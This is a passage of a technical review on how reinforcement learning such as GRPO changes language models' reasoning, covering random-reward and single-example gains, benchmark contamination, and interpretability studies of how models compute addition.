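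The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT, then with GRPO. One version of the reward required the whole answer to be correct, and the other gave partial credit for using the right elements and arranging them in the right pattern. GRPO improved on SFT in every test, with either reward. The table gives the chance of a correct answer within one, five and ten attempts on SCAN's longer outputs and on the hardest version of CFQ, a test that asks for database queries.

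| Test | Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | SFT | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | GRPO, whole answer | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | GRPO, partial credit | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| CFQ, new combinations | SFT | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| CFQ, new combinations | GRPO, whole answer | 81.6% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
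| CFQ, new combinations | GRPO, partial credit | 83.4% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

On SCAN, GRPO with partial credit more than doubled the SFT score when models had one attempt, but the difference almost disappeared with ten. Yue and colleagues would predict this result. Fu and Liu's explanation is that the correct answer was often already among the model's likely candidates, and training moved it to the top. When the SFT models made mistakes, they tended to produce three-token sequences that were common in the training data, and GRPO weakened this tendency.

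Success also fell as the outputs grew longer. After GRPO with partial credit, Llama's outputs included 98% of the required actions and matched the pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% of its sequences on this test were entirely correct.

### What pretraining has to supply

Ni and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why the starting model sets the limit. Let Q be the probability that the starting model answers a given prompt correctly. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each correct response by a = e^(1/β) and rescales, so the new probability of a correct answer is

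aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a. With β = 0.2, a is about 148. A model that is right 1% of the time would improve to about 60%, but one that is right once in a million attempts would improve only to about 0.015%. If Q is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

The result is correct for the objective it describes, but it limits actual training less than it seems to. As β approaches zero, the best policy's accuracy approaches 100% for any Q above zero, and some trainers leave out the KL penalty entirely. Sampling is then the practical obstacle. If Q is one in a million, a run with 100,000 rollouts has only about a 10% chance of producing even one correct answer. The formula also assumes a fixed reward and treats each prompt separately. Sun and colleagues overcame the sampling problem by changing the reward and by first training on related problems.

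Ni and colleagues tested their argument on transformers with about 45 million parameters, which they pretrained from scratch on 67 million examples. The tasks involved operations on short strings of characters, such as replacing each character according to a fixed mapping or moving the first character to the end. After pretraining, they trained the models with SFT on 2,000 examples and GRPO on 1,000. The table shows accuracy when pretraining contained no examples of the target task, and how much accuracy rose when it contained some.

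| Target task | Other tasks in pretraining | Accuracy before and after GRPO, no exposure | Gain with some exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three replacement steps | One or two steps | 0% → 0% | 8 to 39 points |
| Strings of seven characters | Five or six characters | 0% → 0% | Up to 21 points |
| Same mapping, new symbols | Original symbols | 0% → 0% | Up to 30 points |
| One replacement and one move | Two replacements, or two moves | 0% → 0% | Up to 6 or 10 points, depending on the order |
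| One replacement step | Two or three steps | 0% → about 6% | Up to 36 points |

A little exposure during pretraining made a large difference. When 2.5% of the pretraining examples mixed the two operations, the model got 75% of such problems right before GRPO, so GRPO had less room to improve it. Gains from GRPO were generally largest where the model already solved some problems but still failed many.

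The tests that produced these zeros were severe. A model that has never encountered a symbol has had no chance to learn what it stands for. In the test that mixed operations, every pretraining example in the no-exposure condition used the same operation twice. A model could therefore have learned to read the first instruction and apply it twice, without needing the general skill of following two instructions in turn. Ni and colleagues also did not give the kind of partial credit that worked on HAS. A model with 500 million parameters did no better with new symbols, so size alone was not the problem there.

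One of the tests failed because of formatting. Models trained on longer strings often wrote the wrong number of filler characters when given shorter strings, so their answers were marked wrong even when nearly right. GRPO did not correct this, which suggests that an apparently trivial formatting error can be as hard to fix as a missing skill if the model never produces the right format by chance.

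Ordinary models also improve unevenly. In Ni and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 31 points on MATH-500 but by only 5 on a set of questions about drugs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1 point on MATH-500 and 17 on the drug questions. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. That is plausible, but only the Llama model had been tuned to follow instructions beforehand, so part of Qwen's gain in mathematics may have come from learning the answer format.

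### How far one account goes

One simple hypothesis is that reinforcement learning combines and extends skills the model can already sometimes use, and stalls where no rollout succeeds. Most of the experiments measured success before training, which allows a fairly direct test of this hypothesis.

| Task | Success before reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-digit multiplication, 25% worked examples | About 25% when sampling | About 100% |
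| Seven-digit multiplication, 10% worked examples | Worked method not learned | No improvement |
| HAS programs, reward for full success only | None in 128 attempts per problem | No improvement |
| HAS programs, partial credit first | None in 128 attempts per problem | Nearly 100% |
| PREPEND programs, partial credit | None | None |
| Combined questions with a new relation | 24% | Nearly doubled |
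| Three replacement steps, none in pretraining | 0% | 0% |
| One replacement step, only longer chains in pretraining | 0% | About 6% |

The account fits most of the rows but needs a change to fit HAS, where learning started without a single fully correct program. Some programs passed more test cases than others, so their rewards differed, and GRPO could learn from that difference.

A difference in reward alone is not enough. PREPEND programs earned different amounts of partial credit but never became correct, and the larger model in the student project learned from partial credit to give answers of the right length. Partial credit helps when the responses that earn more of it are also closer to a full solution. A reward for each correct carry would probably meet this condition better than a reward for the number of matching characters.

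The single replacement step looks like an exception, since accuracy on it rose from zero without any examples in pretraining. Ni and colleagues explain that one step is part of the longer chains the model had learned. If the model sometimes stopped early during sampling, it would have produced the correct short answer, which GRPO could have rewarded. A model that scores 0% on a test may still succeed occasionally in thousands of training rollouts.

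This flexibility is also the account's main weakness, because whenever a model learns something, one can usually find a simpler skill it already had and say that training extended it. Researchers can test the account only if they name the component skills in advance and remove them one at a time. Cheng and colleagues did this with recall and reading, and Ni and colleagues came close by leaving tasks out of pretraining. Sun and colleagues did not measure which parts of HAS their model could already do, so the account fits their result equally well whether the model assembled a known method in a new language or found one it had never used.

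## Gains from random rewards, single examples and leaked test questions

Partial credit on HAS still depended on how good a program was, but some models improve even when the reward carries no information about the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, and varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model got 49.4% of MATH-500 right. The table shows what each rule added to that score.

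| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | Its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | It puts any answer in a box, a marker like Du and colleagues' tags | 13.8 points |

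For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong. If the model most often answered 78 to "23 + 45 =", a response ending in 78 earned 1, while one ending in the correct answer, 68, earned 0. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers can still help because many of them come from mostly correct reasoning, and because a response earns the reward only if the checker can find an answer in it.

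The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models and found that other model families gained much less. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. The Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards. All the models had the same training set-up, so the difference probably comes from what each had learned beforehand.

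### How a random reward can change a model

GRPO has a component that keeps the effects of random rewards from cancelling out completely. The trainer usually makes several updates on each batch of rollouts. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the batch. GRPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. The update stops raising a token once ρ passes the upper limit, and stops lowering it once ρ passes the lower one. Between the limits, random upward and downward pushes cancel. Below the lower limit only the upward pushes remain, and above the upper limit only the downward ones do.

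Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with ε = 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so random updates raise the token's probability on average. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and small random updates rarely take it past either. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to write. If a model answers 68 with probability 0.85, that probability would rise, and the same would happen if its answer were 78.

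Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, and the gain from random rewards did not reappear within 650 steps. Performance in unclipped runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. Clipping is now their main explanation for the gain, and in a February 2026 revision they add that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's probabilities are.

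### A habit of writing code

One habit that random rewards strengthened was writing Python. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained code, although the model could not run the code and had to invent its output. It was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had not changed, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for a little under half of the gain.

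The researchers also induced the habit without any training, by starting each response with a sentence that announced a solution in Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only a model that is already good at it.

When only responses without Python could earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, which suggests that it had worked largely by encouraging code. The wrong-answer reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition may be another. The correct-answer reward also still helped. In training with that reward but without this restriction, the share of responses with code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words, which suggests that correct rewards did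 more than strengthen the code habit.

### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, rewarded correct answers but used only one training problem. Each batch held 128 copies of it, with eight rollouts per copy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the best single problem raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, did no better on MATH-500 and raised the average to 35.9%.

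Another successful problem asks for a wind speed, which is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.7. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, so the reward favoured a slightly wrong answer. In 128 attempts before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6% of the time, so it could already do nearly all of the problem.

Scores on other problems rose in all seven subject areas of MATH-500, which would not have happened if training had reinforced only the link between this problem and 12.8. The number theory score, for instance, rose from 24% to 79%, although the wind problem is algebra. The model was getting the training problem right almost every time before step 100, but its average on the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860 its responses to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, while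 its responses to test problems were still readable.

This is strong evidence that the update affects something many problems share. As in the toy case, that could be a general skill or a habit of presentation. To see how much the reward contributed, Wang, Yang and colleagues changed which answer was rewarded. They also trained with only an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens and doesn't depend on the answer.

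| Training on the wind problem | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |
| Full training, rewarded answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| Full training, rewarded answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Full training, rewarded answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Full training, rewarded answer 12.8 | 74.8% |

The model had practically no chance of answering 929725, so that run was nearly the same as training without a reward. About 27 of the 39 points gained in the best run therefore required no information about the answer. Rewarding 12.7 or 12.8 added roughly ten more points, while rewarding 4, which the model sometimes answered, gave a worse result than no reward.

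The starting score was low partly because the untrained model often failed to present an answer. On one test problem, it repeated the word "Highlight". Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some single problems, and from the full set, to fixing this failure, but they found a clear additional gain from the wind problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from an average of 17.5% to 19.0% with the wind problem and 19.8% with all 1,209 problems.

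*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology. Because one mathematics problem can hardly teach a model chemistry, the training more likely changes how the model approaches problems in general, or how reliably it uses what it already knows.

### Completing truncated questions

Wu and colleagues propose another reason why Qwen gains so easily: its pretraining data contained the test questions. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. A model that has never seen "Ana has 23 stamps and buys 45 more" can't know that 45 follows "buys". The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly, and how often Qwen's continuation contained the correct answer. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

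| Benchmark | Exact completion, Llama-3.1-8B | Exact completion, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen's accuracy, 60% of the question | Qwen's accuracy, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| MinervaMath | 0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

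The exact completions are hard to explain unless the questions were in Qwen's training data. It cannot complete questions from AIME 2025 or the new edition of LiveMathBench, which were both released after the model.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that Qwen answered 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. That Llama model is a poor comparison because it answered only 1.6% of the full questions. Its instruction-tuned version is a better one, since it answered 43.6% of the full questions. It also answered 15.0% of the truncated ones, which is still far below Qwen's score. Either some answers can be guessed from an incomplete question or Llama had seen a few of them too.

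Shao and colleagues' results on AIME are consistent with contamination. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points, but on the 2025 questions every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence on its own.

Leaked answers probably don't explain all of the gains. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when familiar benchmark problems have new numbers, which would make a memorized answer wrong. But the model stops writing code when the same problems have a new story. It may have learned methods from the leaked solutions and cues for when to use them.

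### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation to test the rewards on questions that could not have leaked. A program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions that take 1 to 20 operations to evaluate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on expressions with five and with ten operations, using 700 for training and 300 for validation each time.

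Many of the answers have long decimal expansions, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so the reward gave partial credit. For a response a and a correct answer b, it was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For 23 + 45, an answer of 68 would earn 1, 67 about 0.49 and 78 about 0.43.

Correct rewards steadily improved the model on both five-operation and ten-operation problems. The trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. Random and wrong-answer rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-operation problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to format, and these gains faded on ten-operation problems. An inverted reward, which gave higher scores to worse answers, quickly ruined performance.

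Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. But the model was also less confident on the ten-operation problems than on MATH-500, typically giving the digits of its answers a probability of about 0.5. Their own clipping argument implies that random rewards do little at that level of confidence, whether or not the questions have leaked. A better control would use new questions that the model can answer confidently, such as two-digit sums, with a prompt that makes it present the answers badly. If random rewards helped on those questions, the gain could not come from leaked answers.

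Another piece of their evidence has the same problem. After training on random rewards, the model's responses overlapped with its earlier ones much more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on RandomCalculation (0.25). A model would repeat itself this way if it remembered the solution, but also if it was sure of its method.

### A proposed retrieval circuit

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards to look for an internal mechanism that retrieves stored answers.

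They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens, it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where x is the question and y_<t stands for the answer tokens before y_t. If the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.9 it is about 1.1. During training on wrong-answer rewards, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's answer perplexity stayed high.

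Yan and colleagues interpret this as a shift from reasoning to recall. The rise for the full text is weak evidence of that, since Llama shows it too and GRPO doesn't train a model to predict questions. The fall for the answers is stronger evidence, but a model that had improved at solving the questions would also give the correct answers more probability.

To locate the change, the researchers labelled a question leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and stable if it was right both times. They then copied activations from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, and measured how much of the improvement appeared. Copying MLP activations had much more effect than copying attention-head activations. The effect was high from the early layers up to layer 20 of 28, and dropped sharply at layer 21.

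Earlier layers did well too, so the case for layers 18 to 20 depends on other measurements. Activations for leaked and stable questions diverged most in layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier told the two groups apart best at layer 20. In one example, a signal first appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted the answer. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval and that the layers from 21 onward adapt to the signal. They base the second claim on an experiment in which overwriting parts of an MLP changed the output most at layers 21 and 22.

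They also put the original MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model and tested it on the leaked questions.

| Model | MATH-500, "leaked" questions | MinervaMath, "leaked" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their original weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. With trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's score, so these layers are not enough to produce the gain on their own.

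In another experiment, Yan and colleagues scaled the activations of ten MLP neurons at a time. In layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. On a leak-free benchmark, scaling had no consistent effect. But the selection method favored neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer, and turning these up could raise accuracy whether the model had remembered the answer or worked it out.

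They then restricted the intervention to questions that a classifier flagged as likely to trigger retrieval. It never acted on questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. It acted on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. The model therefore kept most of its new correct answers, either because they didn't depend on this mechanism or because the intervention was too weak to stop it.

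Llama and OLMo showed no comparable pattern, but they had hardly improved, so copying activations could restore little. Qwen3-8B is a better comparison because it did improve and could complete truncated questions. Copying its activations gave a pattern like Llama's, but some of the other measurements resembled those for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The main weakness is the definition of a leaked question. A question would also count as leaked if its answer turned from wrong to right because of better formatting, more frequent use of code, or luck. If a model solves a question half the time, it will go from wrong to right in a quarter of before-and-after comparisons even without training. Luck is a serious concern here because the original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly got wrong.

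The sample responses are mixed evidence of memorization. The answer to one leaked question is a + b, where a < x < b is the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. In the correct response, the model derived −1 < x < 5 and added the ends to get 4. In the incorrect one, it failed to add 1 to the upper end and got 3, which looks like a mistake in the working rather than a failure of memory. Another question is to find an infinite sum, whose value is 2. With the chosen neurons turned up, the model listed partial sums that rose past 2.5 but then gave 2 as their limit, which does look like a remembered answer.

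Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found almost no exact completions there, and restoring layers 18 to 20 still lowered the score by more points than on MATH-500. These layers may therefore do something besides retrieving leaked answers. A stronger experiment would use the completion test to choose leaked questions, whether or not the model's answer had changed, and then alter a number in each. A model that retrieves answers would tend to give the old one, such as 68 when the altered sum is 24 + 45.

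### Controls for each kind of gain

These experiments point to three ways in which a score can rise without a new skill. Each needs a different control.

| Source of the gain | Effect on "23 + 45 =" | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved answers | The model recalls 68 more reliably | Questions created after the model's training data were collected |
| Better format | The model puts 68 where the checker can find it | Strict and lenient grading, and a base model with its best prompt |
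| An existing habit | The model writes out the columns more often, as it sometimes did before | A base model prompted to use the habit, and scores over many attempts |

A model's score can depend heavily on the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Without any training, it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. When Shao and colleagues trained the model with random rewards, it reached 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. With correct rewards it reached 78.5%, about six points above that score. The same team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt with irrelevant text raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted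 base model before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

Testing on new questions rules out gains from remembering answers, but a model could still score higher by formatting its answers better or using an existing habit more often. Giving the model many attempts before reinforcement learning gives it more chances to do both, so its best of 16 on RandomCalculation is a demanding baseline. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed this baseline on questions that could not have leaked. This is the best evidence among these experiments that reinforcement learning improved the calculation itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass its own best of 16 with the same rewards.

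## Where addition is computed inside a language model

If correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's calculation itself, they must have changed the parts of the model that calculate. The main studies of such parts examine models that learned to add by predicting text or from supervised examples, without reinforcement learning. These studies describe the mechanisms that a reward for "23 + 45 = 68" would have to strengthen.

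### A small network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how one very small network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the network trained on a random 30% of them. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a delayed improvement that is the original meaning of "grokking".

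The network's method resembles moving the hand of a clock. On a clock face, which works modulo 12, each hour is 30°. Adding 8 and 7 means turning the hand 240° from 12 and then another 210°. The total is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3.

The network does this with sines and cosines. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step, and combines two numbers using the identities

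cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 7 on the clock, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.87 and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer, 3, and lower for every other hour.

With a single dial, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct answer, which scores 1. On the clock, 2 and 4 both score 0.87, and modulo 113 the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several dials with different step sizes and adds up their scores. If the clock had a second dial with steps of 150°, the answers 2 and 4 would score −0.87 on it, cancelling their scores on the first. The correct answer would then total 2, and no wrong answer would total more than 1.

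The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five dials, each with its own frequency. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output considerably raised the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct answer). Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so they were slightly hindering the network.

### How rotation displaced the stored answers

The researchers tested two altered versions of the network throughout training to see when it switched methods. The first kept only the five frequencies, which showed how well rotation worked by itself. The second removed those frequencies, and its loss on the training pairs showed how much the network still relied on stored answers.

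For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the five frequencies made it do steadily worse on the training pairs, so it was coming to rely on rotation. The ordinary training and test losses hardly moved meanwhile. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost most of the memorised answers, and its performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general one.

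Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushed the network to switch. It acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so it favours a solution that many examples share. In the toy adder described earlier, raising the scores of ten training prompts by 2 takes 4 units of squared weight if the shared adder does it, and 40 if ten stored answers do. The network never grokked without weight decay or some similar constraint. With enough training pairs, its performance on training and test pairs improved together, without a delay.

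A reward for correct answers would have contributed almost nothing to this switch, because the network already answered every training pair correctly, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rollouts in a group are correct.

### Rough size and exact remainders

Pretrained language models also use repeating patterns to compute ordinary sums, which don't wrap around at 113. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of the held-out sums right.

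Zhou and colleagues converted the activations at each of the model's 48 layers into a predicted answer. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum. Later layers made it exact. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model calculates the sum, since a model that looked up the answer would more likely produce it at one particular layer.

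The study found that the model represents numbers with Fourier features, patterns in the activations that rise and fall at regular intervals as the number increases. A feature with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with a period of 10 depends on the last digit. Features with periods in the hundreds change slowly and indicate rough size. For 23 + 45, the slow features might favour every number from 60 to 75, while those with short periods would favour even numbers and numbers ending in 8, so only 68 fits both.

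The researchers then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about ten or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs, or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Outputs altered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly computes its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The model's mistakes fit this account. Removing slow waves from the MLPs led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit, while removing fast waves from attention led to answers that were off by less than 6. The MLPs must also contribute to the remainders, because removing fast waves from both the MLPs and attention did much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

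These features came from pretraining. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch had none of them and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) reached 54% from scratch. When it started with the pretrained representations of the number tokens and learned everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. A model's representation of numbers can therefore contain much of what it needs for addition before it is trained on sums.

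### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models add whole numbers by a version of the clock method. They studied the pretrained models GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

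In their account, a model places each number on a generalised helix. An ordinary helix, like a spring, goes round in a circle while moving steadily in one direction. The generalised helix combines a straight line with four circles, whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The table shows the steps for 23 + 45, with positions on the circles given as fractions of a turn and whole turns dropped.

| Component | 23 | 45 | Sum | What it indicates |
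|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, period 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | The answer is even |
| Circle, period 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | It ends in 3 or 8 |
| Circle, period 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | It ends in 8 |
| Circle, period 100 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 | It is 68 or 168 |
| Line | 23 | 45 | 68 | It is about 68 |

The model could add using the line alone if it represented the line perfectly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and found an almost perfect match (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, because neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line. They are further apart on the circles, which makes them easier to distinguish.

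GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for 23 and 45 to the final position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine these two helices into one for 68. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more attention heads, turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

The main evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum such as 31 + 45 and replaced the activations at the first number with those for 23. If these activations carry the number, the model should shift towards 68, the answer to 23 + 45. The real activations raised the new answer's logit by 8.34 on average at the most effective layer, and activations rebuilt from the nine values that define a position on the helix raised it by 7.21. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the match isn't just due to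 a flexible formula. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activations at that layer.

It is still unclear how the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same identities as the small network, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The account also fits some models and tasks less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the answer explained less of the model's behaviour than in the other two models. In GPT-J, a helix carried less of the relevant information than a general nine-dimensional summary did for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

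Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which suggests that carrying was not the problem. The researchers instead suspect the final stage, where the model converts the helix into scores for possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the correct answer is 68, both 58 and 78 also score well.

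Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention computes the remainders, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark find that MLPs do most of the adding. The two groups studied different models and may also have measured different stages of the computation. Five of GPT-J's 20 most important attention heads take a finished sum from earlier MLPs and pass it towards the output. Such heads would appear to compute remainders in an analysis of what each layer contributes to the answer, even if they only passed them on.

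### Many partial rules

The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues describe seems much less orderly. They first patched whole attention heads and MLPs to find which ones matter. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads move information to the final position, and MLPs from about layer 16 onwards write the answer there. This circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations, by a measure based on the correct answer's logit. About 200 neurons in each of those later MLPs, or 1.5% of its neurons, were enough for the arithmetic.

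They then checked each important neuron against a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". A neuron matched a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

The researchers tested whether the rules affect the answer by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems that the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still solved most of the covered problems, partly because several rules support each answer. Switching off the neurons for many relevant rules at once reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

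Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout pretraining, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the rules as they formed. The number of rules grew gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced another method. In the small network, by contrast, rotation replaced stored answers. However, the researchers began at step 23,000, the earliest copy they examined that was good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any earlier phase of memorisation.

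### Whether the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 is responding to one position on the circle with period 10, and one that is active for results between 150 and 180 is responding to a stretch of the line, or of a slow wave. If a model stores numbers on a helix, many of the neurons that read it will appear to follow simple rules. Nikankin and colleagues report similar rules in GPT-J, the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the helix most closely.

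Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved but consider them only part of a larger collection. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons in the heuristics study look unlike any they found in GPT-J, and think Llama probably uses a modified method. The remaining dispute is whether the parts form one coordinated procedure or a loose set of rules that usually agree. GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 don't settle this, because they would result from either a clock method with a weak final stage or a set of rules that is better at the last digit than at the size of the sum.

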